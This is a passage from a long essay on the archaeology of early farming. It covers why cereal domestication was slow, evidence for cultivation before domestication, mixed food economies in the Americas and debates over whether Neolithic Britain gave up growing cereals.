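No crop kept the same rate throughout. Selection on barley rose from under 0.002 to over 0.003 during the ninth millennium BC and then fell, and einkorn followed a similar course. The values also depend on the method, and those of Allaby and colleagues differ from those Fuller and colleagues published in 2014. But the archaeological estimates differ from the field trials by a factor of 100 or more, which is probably too much for differences in method to explain.

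When the selection coefficient *s* is 0.001, among the lowest values, a trait needs about 10,700 years to rise from one plant in 100,000 to 30%. Allaby and colleagues used similar reasoning to date the start of selection on barley to about 20,000 BC in the southern Levant, but only about 10,500 BC in the northern Levant. They suggest that heavy gathering might have been enough to favour tougher ears, and do not conclude that people were farming at the height of the ice age. The early date is also fragile, because if a tenth of the scars in a truly wild stand are rough, the same calculation would wrongly give more than 9,000 years of selection.

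### Why was selection so weak?

Early reaping, the most obvious explanation, is not enough to account for the delay. At Jalès, flint-sickle harvests of half-green einkorn lost between 5% and 20% of the spikelets. If those losses were the wild plants' only disadvantage, the selection coefficient, *s*, would be between 0.05 and 0.2, and domestication would take 60 to 280 years. For *s* to be as low as 0.005, people would have had to lose only one spikelet in 200 every year.

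Beating grain into baskets could do more to delay domestication, since it favours the wild type. A community that reaped some fields and beat others might have kept the two effects nearly in balance. Beating yields the most grain per hour of work but wastes land, because a single pass misses so much. Allaby and colleagues found that selection strengthened around 8000 BC, most steeply in the northern Levant, where more elaborate sickles were then becoming common. They found no such change in the southern Levant. The match with sickles suggests that harvesting methods mattered, but other habits may have changed along with the tools.

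Wild seed could also have slowed domestication. It could enter a crop from spikelets that had fallen in the field, or from wild stands that people used to top up their stores. Suppose tough-eared plants have an advantage of 0.1, but 9.5% of the plants that come up each year grow from wild seed. While tough ears are rare, the two effects nearly cancel out, leaving a net advantage of about 0.005. The trait would then stall at about 5% of plants, where the yearly gain equals the yearly inflow of wild seed. Allaby and colleagues allow for something like this, a long-lasting balance in which a crop stays partly wild. Such a crop can become fully domesticated only if the inflow of wild seed dwindles.

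Crop failure could have the same effect more suddenly. If drought or spoiled stores left a village with no seed, restocking from wild stands could erase generations of change in one season. Getting seed from neighbours would avoid that loss.

Cross-breeding with wild plants seems a minor cause of the delay. Wild wheats and barley fertilise themselves at least 95% of the time, and wheat probably over 99%. Since pollen supplies only half of a seed's genes, crossing at a rate of 1% could bring in wild genes at no more than 0.5% a year. That would matter a good deal if the selection coefficient *s* were 0.005 but hardly at all if it were 0.1, so crossing could have slowed selection much only if selection was already weak.

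Domestication may have been slow regardless of what people wanted, because a plant population can withstand only so much selection at once. Each trait spreads because plants without it die or leave fewer offspring, and domestication changed dozens of genes. Allaby and colleagues argue that selection on each gene therefore had to be weak, and that their values of *s*, the selection coefficient, are about what this argument predicts.

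The remaining explanation is deliberate avoidance, which Graeber and Wengrow prefer. In its simplest form it cannot be right, because nobody could have set out to avoid tough ears when only one ear in a million was tough. Hillman and Davies think farmers would have begun to notice them only when they made up 1% to 5% of the crop, though Peleg and colleagues think half-shattering ears would have been visible sooner, even in wild stands. Once tough ears reached that share, a farmer who wanted them could have sown them separately and had enough seed for every field within a few years. In the record, crops stayed mixed for many centuries after that point, so either people could not pick out the tough ears, which is quite possible if they reaped before any ear shattered, or they didn't much care.

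A better version of the argument is that people avoided the work of clearing new land and gathered wild grain when it was handy, and the crop stayed wild as a side effect. Some of the causes of weak selection are habits of people who put little work into their fields. But families who depended on grain might also harvest it by beating it into baskets because that was quickest, and a village that ran out of seed after a drought had no choice but to start again. Slow domestication is therefore compatible with a light commitment to farming but is not evidence of it.

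### When did cultivation begin?

All this assumes that people were sowing cereals throughout the slow change. The evidence for sowing before domestication is indirect, and it has weakened since Graeber and Wengrow wrote. *A systematic review of wild grass exploitation* (2018) lists three kinds: an increase in grain size over time, crop ancestors gradually replacing other wild foods, and the seeds of plants that look like field weeds.

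The evidence from weeds has held up worst. In 2021, Weide, Hodgson, Leschner and colleagues found that the supposed weeds also grow among uncultivated wild cereals in the southern Levant. Archaeologists have identified most of the seeds only to genus, and a genus can include both field weeds and grassland plants, so the seeds do not show that there were fields.

Whitlam and colleagues have since examined weeds and grain size together at two sites 25 kilometres apart in southern Jordan. People lived at Sharara around 9200 BC, and at el-Hemmeh from about 9400 to 8700 BC and again from 7500 to 7000 BC. The barley and emmer were wild in the early phases and domesticated in the late one. To find out whether people had tilled the ground, the team looked at how long the accompanying wild plants flower, which differs between species of disturbed and undisturbed soil. Eight of the nine early samples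 pointed to untilled ground. The ninth was borderline and probably contained plant remains from several sources.

Their work on grain size also means that large grains alone are no longer good evidence of cultivation. Many archaeologists have read large grains as a genetic response to sowing in tilled soil. Yet the wild barley from early el-Hemmeh averaged 2.40 millimetres in breadth, close to the 2.47 millimetres of domesticated barley from the same place more than a thousand years later. Carbon isotopes, which reflect how much water a plant had while its grain was filling, showed that larger grains tended to come from better-watered plants. Water accounted for only about a quarter of the variation at el-Hemmeh, and Sharara's barley had smaller grains despite growing in wetter conditions, so inherited differences mattered too.

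Whitlam and colleagues think people may still have managed cereals by keeping grazing animals off the stands and resowing them from time to time. They ask for a new definition of pre-domestication cultivation that does not assume yearly tillage. This supports Graeber and Wengrow's picture of light methods, but it also makes their 3,000 years harder to interpret. In the earliest part of that period, people may only have been tending or gathering wild stands, in which case they had not yet started farming and that part of the delay does not show them holding back from it. The rest of the delay is still many times the 200 years of the slower experimental estimate. Tough ears were appearing in numbers by about 9000 BC, and Whitlam and colleagues date their dominance across the region to between 7500 and 6300 BC.

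Claims for much older cultivation face similar doubts. Ohalo II was a camp of brush huts on the shore of the Sea of Galilee. *Composite Sickles and Cereal Harvesting Methods at 23,000-Years-Old Ohalo II, Israel* reports more than 50 radiocarbon dates for the site, so its age is secure. Snir, Nadel and colleagues (2015), in *The Origin of Cultivation and Proto-Weeds, Long Before Neolithic Farming*, argued from the plant remains that its inhabitants tried growing cereals on a small scale, and that early forms of weeds had already moved into the plots. The argument depends on those plants having been weeds of cultivation, and Weide and colleagues have shown that this inference can be unsafe. If the trial did take place, it seems to have had no link to later crops, and Allaby and colleagues treat Ohalo II as a probable dead end. It would then be a very early case of people growing food and stopping,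 though they had little to give up because they had gathered wild food all along.

The dispute over Abu Hureyra in Syria is about why people began cultivating plants. Hillman, Hedges and colleagues (2001), in *New evidence of Late Glacial cereal cultivation*, argued that foragers took up cultivation there some 13,000 years ago, when the Younger Dryas, a sudden return to cold and dry conditions, reduced their supply of wild staples. A later reassessment of the same plant remains explains the changes without cultivation, as the result of people eating a wider range of wild plants when woodland retreated and the best foods became scarce. Peleg and colleagues also find the case for cultivation hard to support from weeds, plants growing outside their natural range, wear on sickle blades or grain size. Moore and colleagues (2023), in *Comet airbursts triggered major climate change 12,800 years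 ago*, still hold that the cold spell started the move to farming. The explanation without cultivation seems safer because it assumes only that hungry foragers ate the wild plants that were still available.

### Two histories, one curve

Even if people were sowing, at least from about 9000 BC, the rise of tough ears does not show whether they sowed every year. In two hypothetical regions, one cereal plant in 10,000 has tough ears at the start. In the first, every family sows every year and reaps in a way that gives tough ears an advantage of only 0.005. In the second, the advantage is 0.02, but families keep abandoning their plots, and each year 1.5% of the fields are new ones that returning families have sown with wild seed. Tough ears reach 10% of the crop after about 1,400 years in the first region and about 1,500 in the second. Nobody could tell the two apart from a few hundred charred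 scars with dates that may be centuries out.

After that the regions diverge, and in the second the proportion of tough ears levels off at about 25% unless fewer families quit or those who return start with domesticated seed from their neighbours. Near Eastern cereals did become fully domesticated, so restarts with wild seed must have become rare. But people may have kept leaving farming and returning to it. Once domesticated seed was easy to borrow, a family could give up farming for a generation and take it up again without changing the proportion of tough ears.

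Allaby and colleagues looked for periods when the trend went backwards. In barley and emmer, they found none that explained the data as well as steady progress did. In einkorn, the best explanation for the remains from Çatalhöyük was a loss of selection after an earlier site. These results are only weak evidence against frequent abandonment, because the method links sites on the assumption that tough ears mostly increase. Plants can also become less domesticated without people giving up farming. The clearest case is rice in the lower Yangtze, where the share of domesticated forms fell at some later sites while people were farming harder. Allaby and colleagues connect the fall with more irrigation, which gave wild and weedy rice new places to grow.

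Evidence from a single place is much better. At Tianluoshan, a rice-growing village in the lower Yangtze, domesticated forms of rice gradually became more common over 300 to 400 years of continuous settlement. That looks like steady cultivation under weak selection, at least in this village.

Archaeologists would need a similar run of closely dated layers to show people moving in and out of farming. In those layers, crops would dwindle and wild foods increase while the houses and tools stayed the same. Weeds from the fields could show whether people stopped tilling. Ancient DNA from the grain might show whether those who came back to farming used their old seed, a neighbour's, or fresh seed from the hills. Such sequences are hard to find in the Near East for the relevant centuries. El-Hemmeh has both wild and domesticated cereals, but 1,200 years separate its two phases, and the ears changed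 during that gap.

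## Could societies grow some food for centuries without becoming farmers?

Archaeologists can often tell what mix of grown and wild food people in a region ate and for how long, although they can seldom follow one village out of farming and back. From that mix, they can often tell whether people came to depend on crops soon after they began planting them.

### Bruce Smith's middle ground

Many archaeologists once sorted all societies into foragers and farmers. Smith's *Low-Level Food Production* (2001) describes the assumptions that came with this division: the boundary is thin, societies cross it quickly, and none turn back. Scholars called societies that fitted neither category "complex" hunter-gatherers or "incipient" farmers, which kept the two categories intact.

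Smith calls a society agricultural if domesticated plants and animals supply more than about 30 to 50% of its calories over the year. He gives a range because he expects this share to rise gradually from one society to the next, with no natural break. Foragers live entirely on wild species. The societies in between practise low-level food production, which means they deliberately and repeatedly help chosen species in particular places, for example by weeding, tilling, transplanting or sowing.

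Smith divides low-level food producers into those with domesticated species and those without, because domestication is easy to see in excavated remains, but he doubts that it reveals much about how people lived. The occupants of Guilá Naquitz, a cave in southern Mexico, grew domesticated squash but otherwise lived much like simple foragers. The Owens Valley Paiute of eastern California had no domesticated crops, yet they ran a large irrigation system. Each year the men dammed creeks and led the water through ditches up to 6.5 kilometres long to meadows where wild hyacinth, nutgrass and other edible roots grew. They did not plant or till these meadows.

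The Paiute system took shape between AD 600 and 1000 and lasted until outsiders disrupted Paiute life in 1863. An anthropologist who recorded it in the 1930s thought the Paiute were "on the verge of horticulture", but the archaeologist Robert Bettinger concluded that the system was an end point. The Paiute could have dug more ditches, but they would have needed a more productive crop, such as maize, to go much further. Smith argues that most economies of the middle ground were also "stable solutions", and that calling them stages on the way to farming assumes they were heading towards it, though many never got there.

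His dietary threshold is hard to apply. The Nuaulu, about 600 people on the Indonesian island of Seram, got 40% of their calories from wild species, 30% from domesticated crops and 30% from groves of sago palm that they tended. Domesticated species supplied 60% of their calories if the tended palms count as domesticated, which would put the Nuaulu well into agriculture, but only 30% if the palms don't count.

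The share of food that comes from crops still strongly affects whether people could go back. If crops supply a share *c* of a community's food and people stop growing them, they must multiply their harvest of wild food by 1/(1 − *c*) to eat as much as before. At 10% they need 11% more wild food, at 30% they need 43% more, and at 50% they need twice as much. At 78%, the average Denham and Donohue found for recent societies whose main crop was a cereal, they need about four and a half times as much, which the land may not be able to supply.

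### Seed crops in eastern North America

Smith's best-documented case is eastern North America, where people grew native plants for thousands of years before maize became important. They domesticated squash, sunflower, goosefoot (a relative of quinoa), erect knotweed (a relative of buckwheat) and sumpweed, which has oily seeds. They also grew maygrass and little barley. *The sleeping crops of eastern North America* (Mueller 2025) dates the first cultivation to about 5000 BC. Smith dates the domestication of at least four of the crops to about 3000 BC, and the shift to maize-centred farming to about 4,000 years later, in AD 900–1100. In Mexico he counts 5,500 years between the first domesticated squash and the first farming villages.

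People in eastern North America kept eating a great deal of wild food throughout the 4,000 years. *Integrative analysis of DNA, macroscopic remains and stable isotopes of dog coprolites* describes the diet of the American Bottom, the Mississippi floodplain opposite modern St Louis, between about AD 600 and 900. People there grew all the crops named above and also ate hickory nuts, acorns, walnuts, fruit, greens, deer, fish and migrating waterfowl. Mueller stresses that much of the "wild" plant food came from trees and other perennials that people managed. People seem to have been burning forests for this purpose from about 1000 BC.

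Archaeologists are much less sure how many calories the seed crops supplied. They can detect maize in human bone because maize takes up carbon differently from most plants and leaves more of the heavier isotope, carbon-13. The native crops have the same kind of carbon signature as nuts and fruit, so bone analysis cannot distinguish them. Human faeces from Mammoth Cave in Kentucky are full of crop seeds, but Smith notes that these may come from food people carried into the cave rather than from everyday meals. He also thinks that Hopewell communities, which flourished from about 200 BC to AD 200, relied on seed crops more than their predecessors had and may have come close to the threshold for agriculture. The crops' share of the diet could therefore have been rising slowly for most of the period. A slow rise fits Smith's "stable solutions" less well than the unchanging record of the Owens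 Valley does, although it would have been spread over some 150 generations.

According to Mueller, maize became a major food across the region only after about AD 850, although foragers in the north-east were growing it by about 300 BC and people in the middle Ohio Valley by about AD 550. The change was then fast. *Isotopic Confirmation of the Timing and Intensity of Maize Consumption* (Emerson, Hedman and Simon 2020) is a study of remains from Cahokia, a settlement in the American Bottom. The magazine Archaeology (2020) reports that the team analysed the remains of more than 100 people and 15 dogs and concluded that maize farming arrived there between AD 900 and 1000. From about 1050 Cahokia grew quickly into a city of perhaps 10,000 people, far too many to return to living on nuts and deer.

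Villages in the area grew larger and more crowded at about the time people took up maize, so it is hard to say which caused which. An economy that had lasted four thousand years ended within one or two centuries. Some farmers kept growing the native crops alongside maize until Europeans colonised the region. Around that time people stopped sowing several of them, and the domesticated forms died out. People clearly abandoned these crops, but they did not leave farming, because they kept growing maize.

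### Gardens and managed forest in Amazonia

According to *Stable isotope evidence for pre-colonial maize agriculture and animal management* (Hermenegildo, Prümers and colleagues, 2024), manioc, squash, sweet potatoes and yams appear across the Amazon basin between about 8000 and 5000 BC, and maize from about 4500 BC. Most large Amazonian societies of the last few thousand years seem to have planted a mixture of crops among useful trees, and they also fished and hunted. Smith cites research by the anthropologist Emilio Moran, who found that forest growing back on old Amazonian plots had many more species useful to people than the forest they had cleared. Anyone who gave up a garden there would therefore have had better foraging.

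*Diversity Characterised Diets in the Late Holocene Amazon Basin*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, reports that bones from the region point to varied diets. Maize became a staple in some places. *Late Holocene dietary and cultural variability on the Xingu River, Amazon Basin* cites a shift toward it on the Orinoco in Venezuela between 800 BC and AD 400, and another on the Ucayali in Peru. But manioc has the same kind of carbon signature as forest plants, so the bones of someone who lived on garden manioc would look much like those of someone who lived on wild fruit. There is therefore good evidence that Amazonians combined many sources of food for thousands of years, but not that they depended only lightly on crops.

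The Casarabe culture of the Bolivian lowlands, which lasted from about AD 500 to 1400, committed to growing maize on a large scale. Its people built at least 189 large mounds and connected them with nearly 1,000 kilometres of canals and causeways. To find the fields that fed them, Lombardo, Hilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Maize monoculture supported pre-Columbian urbanism in southwestern Amazonia*, searched 178 soil samples for phytoliths, microscopic silica bodies that plants leave behind. They found maize throughout the savannah fields and ponds, only occasional traces of squash, manioc and other crops, and no trace of farming in the nearby forest. Canals drained the fields in the wet season, and people could water maize from artificial ponds 10 to 100 metres across in the dry season. Lombardo and colleagues think this allowed at least two harvests a year.

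Hermenegildo and colleagues measured carbon isotopes in the bones of 86 people from two of the mounds. Those who lived between AD 700 and 800 had eaten about as much maize as farmers of the Classic Maya period in Guatemala. Their ducks ate it too, probably because people fed them. Later generations ate less maize, although it remained the basis of their diet. The evidence is too thin to call this a partial retreat from farming. The earliest group has only ten people, and the food that replaced maize could have come from manioc gardens or from increased trade with forested areas to the east. People were also still putting work into maize fields. The pond that Lombardo and colleagues dated was in use around AD 1250 to 1550, long after maize consumption had peaked.

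Archaeologists dispute the word "monoculture". *Maize-based polyculture, not monoculture, sustained precolonial societies in the Brazilian Cerrado* (Chim, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) argues that the Casarabe grew and gathered a wide range of foods. Lombardo and colleagues themselves list manioc, squash, peanuts, yams and palms among the remains from the mounds. Jennifer Watling, a co-author of theirs, told the magazine Pesquisa FAPESP that people had probably managed some of the forest on higher ground. The two sides are partly talking about different things, since people can grow a single crop in their main fields and still eat a varied diet. Whichever word is right, the Casarabe were very probably committed farmers by the definition used here.

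The results from the Cerrado, the savannah of central Brazil, bear more directly on the trap narrative. Chim and colleagues studied 101 people from 37 sites there and in neighbouring regions, nearly all from the last thousand years. Residents of large open-air villages, some with up to 2,000 inhabitants, relied heavily on maize. People from rock shelters in the same savannah ate less maize and had more varied diets, and the two groups overlapped for several centuries. Diamond and Harari expect farmers to overwhelm neighbours who farm less, but the villagers had not done so by the time Europeans arrived. However, the sample from the rock shelters is small, and those people's relationship to the villagers is unknown.

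### Planting, leaving for the hunt and coming back

Some societies divided the year between farming and hunting. The Pawnee, who lived in earth-lodge villages in what is now Nebraska, are a well-recorded case from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. In spring the women planted maize, beans and squash. Once they had hoed the young plants, nearly everyone left for the summer bison hunt and lived in tents on the plains for weeks. They returned in time for the harvest, stored dried maize in underground pits, and left again for a winter hunt.

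This differs from low-level food production because maize was a staple for the Pawnee. Their calendar shows that farming did not have to tie people to their fields all year, a constraint that Harari emphasises. But the Pawnee had not given up farming, since they planned each summer's hunt around the crop ripening at home and came back every September. Still, regular hunting preserved the skills and equipment people would need if they ever gave up farming, as the Cheyenne did when they became full-time bison hunters.

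Anthropologists described a similar routine in central Brazil in the early twentieth century. People spent most of the year hunting and gathering in small groups and returned to their villages at harvest time. Chim and colleagues warn against assuming that people lived this way in the past, because the early accounts ignored what colonialism had done to these societies. Bones from the large maize-growing villages suggest that some people in the region had once lived very differently. The same caution applies to the Nambikwara, the best example of play farming in *The Dawn of Everything*. In their 2018 essay, Graeber and Wengrow themselves criticised other scholars for treating the Nambikwara as a guide to Neolithic life.

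### Did political order change with the seasons?

Graeber and Wengrow make the broader claim that many societies changed their political order with the seasons, along with their way of getting food. In their most striking example, the Cheyenne and Lakota of the nineteenth-century Plains lived for much of the year in small, mobile bands without strong leaders. In late summer they gathered in large camps to prepare for the bison hunt and appointed a police force. The anthropologist Robert Lowie, in a passage that Morris quotes, wrote that in most of these tribes the police confiscated meat from anyone who hunted without permission, whipped offenders, destroyed their property, and killed those who resisted. The police lost their powers after the hunt and the rituals that followed it.

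Which season was more hierarchical varied between societies. Among the Inuit, male elders ruled small family bands in summer, while in winter people shared their wealth in large communal houses. Societies on the Northwest Coast of North America had nobles, slaves and great feasts in winter, then split into smaller, less formal groups for the summer fishing. Graeber and Wengrow conclude that people who saw their institutions dissolve every year knew that no social order was fixed. They argue that theories in which societies evolve from bands to tribes to states cannot explain this, since on those theories the Lakota would evolve into a state each autumn and back into bands each spring.

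Morris replies that evolutionary theories already allow for such shifts. A standard evolutionary textbook by Allen Johnson and Timothy Earle uses the Shoshone of the Great Basin as a case study. In that dry country, families foraged on their own for most of the year. When rabbits were plentiful, several families appointed a "rabbit boss" to organise a drive with nets hundreds of feet long. After the drive, the large group had no reason to stay together and not enough food to do so, so it broke up. Morris thinks the Cheyenne did the same with bison.

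Morris is right that the timing followed the food supply, and Graeber and Wengrow's own examples fit this well. But he seems to underrate the difference in power. A rabbit boss depended on people's willingness to follow him, whereas the police on the Plains could kill. People who could create such a force and disband it every year had solved a real political problem, and the movements of the bison explain the timing better than they explain how people managed it.

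Scheidel finds the seasonal model attractive but objects that Graeber and Wengrow never ask what it depended on. He thinks people could change their institutions so easily because they could forage and move, and most people today can do neither. He also draws the opposite lesson from theirs about the police, since people who regularly accepted strict authority for a few weeks may have been readier to accept it permanently. Both readings fit the evidence. But the peoples in these examples all lived mainly by hunting, fishing or gathering at the time, so the examples aren't evidence that a society living on stored grain could change its institutions as freely.

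### When did mixed economies last?

Plentiful wild food seems to have been the most important condition. Smith quotes the anthropologist Roy Ellen's judgement that the Nuaulu could have lived entirely on undomesticated food "without too much difficulty". Scheidel suggests that the rainforest's abundance made play farming possible in Amazonia. *Ancient DNA reveals the timing and persistence of organellar genetic bottlenecks* notes that the record from eastern North America also counts against the idea that people domesticate plants when a growing population runs short of wild food. Yet some societies committed to farming even where wild food was plentiful. Cahokia grew up on a floodplain rich in fish and waterfowl, and the Casarabe drained their savannahs with forest close by.

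Low population density helps explain the difference. Gathering wild food requires a lot of land, so a small group can make up for a failed garden far more easily than a town can. But density is partly a result of farming, so it is hard to treat as a separate cause. The Owens Valley Paiute also had a dense, settled population by Great Basin standards, yet they remained between foraging and farming for about nine centuries or more.

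The crops also mattered. Scheidel points out that the early centres of domestication that did not produce large states had crops that were hard to store, hard for rulers to seize, or not very productive. He is explaining the absence of states, but the same traits could have kept people from depending on their crops. Storage cannot be the whole reason, because people in eastern North America stored their native seeds and, Mueller reports, set aside some of the best for planting. Low yields are a better explanation there, and Bettinger gives a similar explanation for the irrigated roots of the Owens Valley. If extra work in the fields produced little more food than the same work spent gathering, people had no reason to expand their fields. A more productive crop could change that, but not automatically, as the long delay before maize took over shows.

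Few recorded societies had mixed economies, which is odd if such economies were so durable. In a 1982 sample of 200 societies from the *Ethnographic Atlas*, Eugene Hunn and Nancy Williams found very few that relied on agriculture for between 5% and 45% of their living. Smith answers that by the time anthropologists recorded these societies, most of those in the middle had become farmers or given way to them. He is probably right, and if so, a mixed economy could still have lasted for thousands of years. But his explanation also supports much of Diamond's argument that foragers lost their way of life to neighbouring farmers.

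## Did people in Neolithic Britain give up growing cereals?

The builders of Stonehenge are the best-known people who may have given up a staple crop. Stevens and Fuller (2012), in *Did Neolithic farming fail?*, argued that people in Britain began growing cereals around 4000 BC, lived mainly by herding between about 3300 and 1500 BC, and returned to large-scale arable farming only in the Middle Bronze Age. The great stone monuments, including Stonehenge, date from the herding period. Graeber and Wengrow adopt this account in *The Dawn of Everything*, saying that the builders of Stonehenge had given up cereals and gone back to gathering hazelnuts, but kept their cattle and pigs.

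If people in Neolithic Britain did give up growing cereals, Britain is a better test of the trap narrative than the mixed economies of the Americas, because the first British farmers relied heavily on domesticated species. *The Earliest Farming in Britain* (Rowley-Conwy, Gron and colleagues, 2020) reports that cattle dominate the earliest collections of animal bone and that most of the fat in the earliest pots came from milk. At South Street in Wiltshire, criss-cross furrows made with an ard, a simple plough, survive beneath a burial mound. Ploughing with an ard takes trained oxen and ground free of tree roots, so the furrows suggest that people used fields for years. The field had turned to grass by the time people built the mound, some time between 3565 and 3105 BC.

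Nobody knows how much of these people's food came from cereals. Stevens and Fuller (2015), in *Alternative strategies to agriculture*, note that grinding stones are rare on British Neolithic sites, that people's teeth show little decay, and that the mainland has no grain storage pits from the centuries just before 3350 BC. They suggest that people often ate cereals unground, mixed with wild plants, and perhaps only for part of the year, which would have made cereals easier to give up.

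### Counting dated seeds

Charred grain found in a Neolithic pit may be from a later period, because roots, worms and burrowing animals can carry small seeds down from later fields. At Sewerby Cottage Farm in Yorkshire, excavators thought they had found crops in securely sealed Neolithic features. Of the 15 cereal grains, peas and other legume seeds that laboratories dated, 14 were medieval or later and one was from the Late Bronze Age. All ten of the dated hazelnut shells were Neolithic. Across the British Isles, Stevens and Fuller found that 19% of directly dated crop remains were from about 500 BC or later.

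Stevens and Fuller therefore used only dates measured on the plant remains themselves, more than 700 of them. Their list covers at least 154 sites in England, Wales and Scotland, of which 81 have dated crops and 100 have dated wild foods, mostly hazelnut shell. A radiocarbon date is a spread of probability over many years. Barley from Stoneyhill Farm in Aberdeenshire, for example, probably grew between 3370 and 3110 BC. Adding up the spreads for all the seeds gives a curve, called a summed probability distribution, which is high in centuries with many dates and low in centuries with few.

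Stevens and Fuller treat the height of this curve as a rough measure of population, reasoning that fewer people leave fewer settlements and less burnt food for archaeologists to date. They use the balance between crops and wild foods as a guide to diet. On mainland Britain, dates on all plant foods fell to about 25% of their earlier level. Dates on wild foods fell to 30%, while dates on cereals fell to 13% and then to a trace over the next three centuries.

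The early part of this decline is weaker evidence of a change in diet than it seems. If the three percentages describe the same set of dates, cereals made up about 30% of the plant dates before the fall and 15% after it. Their share halved while the total dropped by three-quarters, so most of the initial loss of cereals was part of a general decline in plant dates. Only the later trace amounts of cereals suggest that people had largely stopped growing them.

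The curve also combines regions with very different amounts of evidence. Stevens and Fuller list nine Welsh sites, but the only dated crop from any of them is an Iron Age grain. The list can't show whether people in Wales gave up cereals, because it contains no Neolithic cereals from there.

This is hard to check with other methods. Bone chemistry cannot distinguish wheat and barley from hazelnuts, because all three have the same kind of carbon signature. Fats in pottery are much better evidence of milk and meat than of porridge.

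### The Scottish objection

In *Did Late Neolithic farming fail or flourish?*, Bishop (2015) tested the argument against Scottish evidence. She concluded that the importance of crops probably varied by locality, and she warned against applying a single model to the whole of the British Isles. An earlier survey of 75 Scottish sites, *Cereals, fruits and nuts in the Scottish Neolithic* (Bishop, Church and Rowley-Conwy, 2009), also found that crops became the mainstay for some groups while wild plants remained important for others. ScARF's *Food and drink* (2012), part of a research framework for Scottish archaeology, reports that people in Scotland used cereals throughout prehistory, and that those in the south relied more on wild foods than those in the north and west.

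Both sides agree that people on the Scottish islands went on growing barley after 3300 BC, but they disagree about the mainland. A second paper, *Summed radiocarbon probability distributions from cereal grains* (Bishop 2015), lists five mainland sites with what Bishop considers secure evidence of late cultivation. Lairg in the Highlands had 3,546 grains in one pit, Stoneyhill Farm had 825, Kinbeachie had 451 and Carsie Mains had 76. The fifth site, Upper Forth Crossing, has two direct dates on barley.

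Stevens and Fuller had already replied that only four of the 13 mainland sites Bishop put forward clearly had more than ten grains. They suspected that the Lairg grain might be older than the charcoal used to date it, because the excavation report seemed inconsistent about where the charcoal came from. Bishop answered that they had confused two cairns, and that the later one had sealed the pit beneath it. She had checked this with the excavator and appears to be right, although dating the grain directly would be better than dating charcoal.

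Even so, her sites do not fill the gap. One barley grain from Kinbeachie, another from Upper Forth Crossing and the charcoal from Carsie Mains all date to between about 3340 and 2920 BC. The ranges are so wide because the curve that converts radiocarbon measurements into calendar years is nearly flat for those centuries, so we can't tell from these dates whether people harvested the barley just before the supposed collapse or 300 years after it. The dates do make it hard to argue that farming ended suddenly around 3350 BC, and Bishop points out that Stevens and Fuller moved the date of the final collapse from 3350 to 2900 BC. But none of the direct dates on cereals from her five sites falls clearly after 2900 BC.

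### Why might the grain be missing?

Bishop gives several reasons why later grain might be scarce even if people kept farming. Many excavations took place before laboratories could date a single cereal grain, so archaeologists dated something else. Even now they may prefer nutshell, because a fragment is usually heavy enough to date and a poorly preserved grain often isn't. If a site has both and the excavator dates only the nutshell, the site enters the curve as a place where people ate nuts. Later ploughing may also have destroyed many Late Neolithic settlements.

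Bishop also thinks the early peak is partly an effect of heavy sampling. Other researchers who use summed dates adjust their figures so that a phase with many dates counts no more than a phase with one, but Stevens and Fuller did not. Their list includes 19 hazelnut shells from a single Early Neolithic enclosure at St Osyth in Essex, all from between 3800 and 3370 BC. A drop after that could partly reflect the lack of a later site with as many dated shells. Bishop borrows the phrase "the archaeology of us" for curves that reflect what archaeologists chose to dig and date.

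Stevens and Fuller argue that research bias should not produce a full cycle of boom, bust and boom, and that the Late Neolithic has had plenty of attention because of its monuments. Neither argument is very strong. Archaeologists could have paid more attention to some periods than to others, which could produce the same cycle. Bishop also notes that people did not usually process or eat their crops at monuments, so digging more of them would not turn up much more grain.

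The failed searches for Neolithic cereals are better evidence for Stevens and Fuller's argument. At Durrington Walls, a large Late Neolithic settlement near Stonehenge, archaeologists excavated carefully and sampled systematically for plant remains, but none of the cereals they dated were Neolithic. The list of dates includes similar cases from pits with Grooved Ware, the characteristic pottery of Late Neolithic Britain. At Kingsmead Quarry in Berkshire, hazelnut from one such pit dates to 2860–2490 BC, but wheat from a Grooved Ware pit there dates to AD 1410–1490. A preference for dating nutshell can't explain these results, because archaeologists did date the grain.

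A few grains seem to date from the gap. Two dates on barley from Standing Stones in East Lothian suggest that people were growing it there between 3000 and 2500 BC. A probable wheat grain from the Stumble in Essex dates to 2870–2340 BC, although the pottery from the site is older. Stevens and Fuller think such farming was either rare and short-lived or held back by local custom, since they would otherwise expect cereals to have spread again. Bishop thinks the same grains may be the visible remains of widespread farming.

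Cereals probably became very scarce in southern England, and wheat seems to have disappeared from Scotland, as Bishop accepts. Whether people abandoned cereals across the whole mainland is less certain. In 2015 Stevens and Fuller wrote that firm evidence for widespread farming in the later Neolithic was "still unproven". That position is easier to defend than the claim that widespread farming had ended.

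### Bad weather or poor soil?

Stevens and Fuller blame the climate for the decline. Farming reached Britain during a warm period. Temperatures then dropped, and the centuries from about 3500 to 3000 BC were wetter across parts of Europe. Prolonged summer rain cuts the harvest and makes grain hard to store, and farmers without good storage have few reserves after a bad year. Barley tolerates cold better than emmer wheat, which could be why the islanders, who grew mostly barley, kept growing cereals. In Stevens and Fuller's account, the islanders responded to uncertainty by putting more effort into farming and storage, while people further south moved around more and ate a wider range of foods.

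The most detailed local evidence comes from Ireland. At Templevanny Lough, a lake in the west, the chemistry and pollen of the mud record wet and dry phases that lasted from 25 to 100 years. During a cool, wet spell from 3360 to 3290 BC, people left the area and woodland grew back completely. They may have farmed somewhere else, and the mud can't show what they ate after they left. Nicki Whitehouse and colleagues, in a 2014 review that Stevens and Fuller cite, also attributed a fall in Ireland's population to climate. They dated 187 crop seeds from Irish Neolithic sites and found that 20 were much later intrusions, so stray grain is a problem in Ireland as well as in Britain.

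Poorer soil may also have mattered. In *Neolithic population crash in northwest Europe associated with agricultural crisis*, Colledge, Conolly and colleagues (2019) found that the region's population grew quickly from about 4000 to 3600 BC, then declined until about 3000 BC. They compared how often different crops and field weeds turned up before, during and after this rise and fall. They linked a drop in cereal production during the decline to a shift toward less fertile soils. Because they used the kinds of plants found as well as the number of radiocarbon dates, their comparison partly avoids Bishop's objections. The people they describe were still sowing cereals, but on worse land, so the study is better evidence for a crisis in farming than for a decision to give it up.

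Stevens and Fuller doubt that farmers had exhausted the soil, because modern experiments show that long cultivation need not do so, and because signs of heavy erosion in Britain generally appear only in the Bronze Age. Stephen Shennan, one of Colledge's co-authors, and other colleagues had earlier argued that climate could not explain why the decline differed between regions. Soil exhaustion and climate are compatible explanations, since poor soil would leave farmers with less to spare in a wet year. *Holocene fluctuations in human population demonstrate repeated links to food production* (Bevan, Colledge and colleagues, 2017) also connects population with food and climate, but it is not an independent check because Stevens, Fuller and Shennan co-wrote it.

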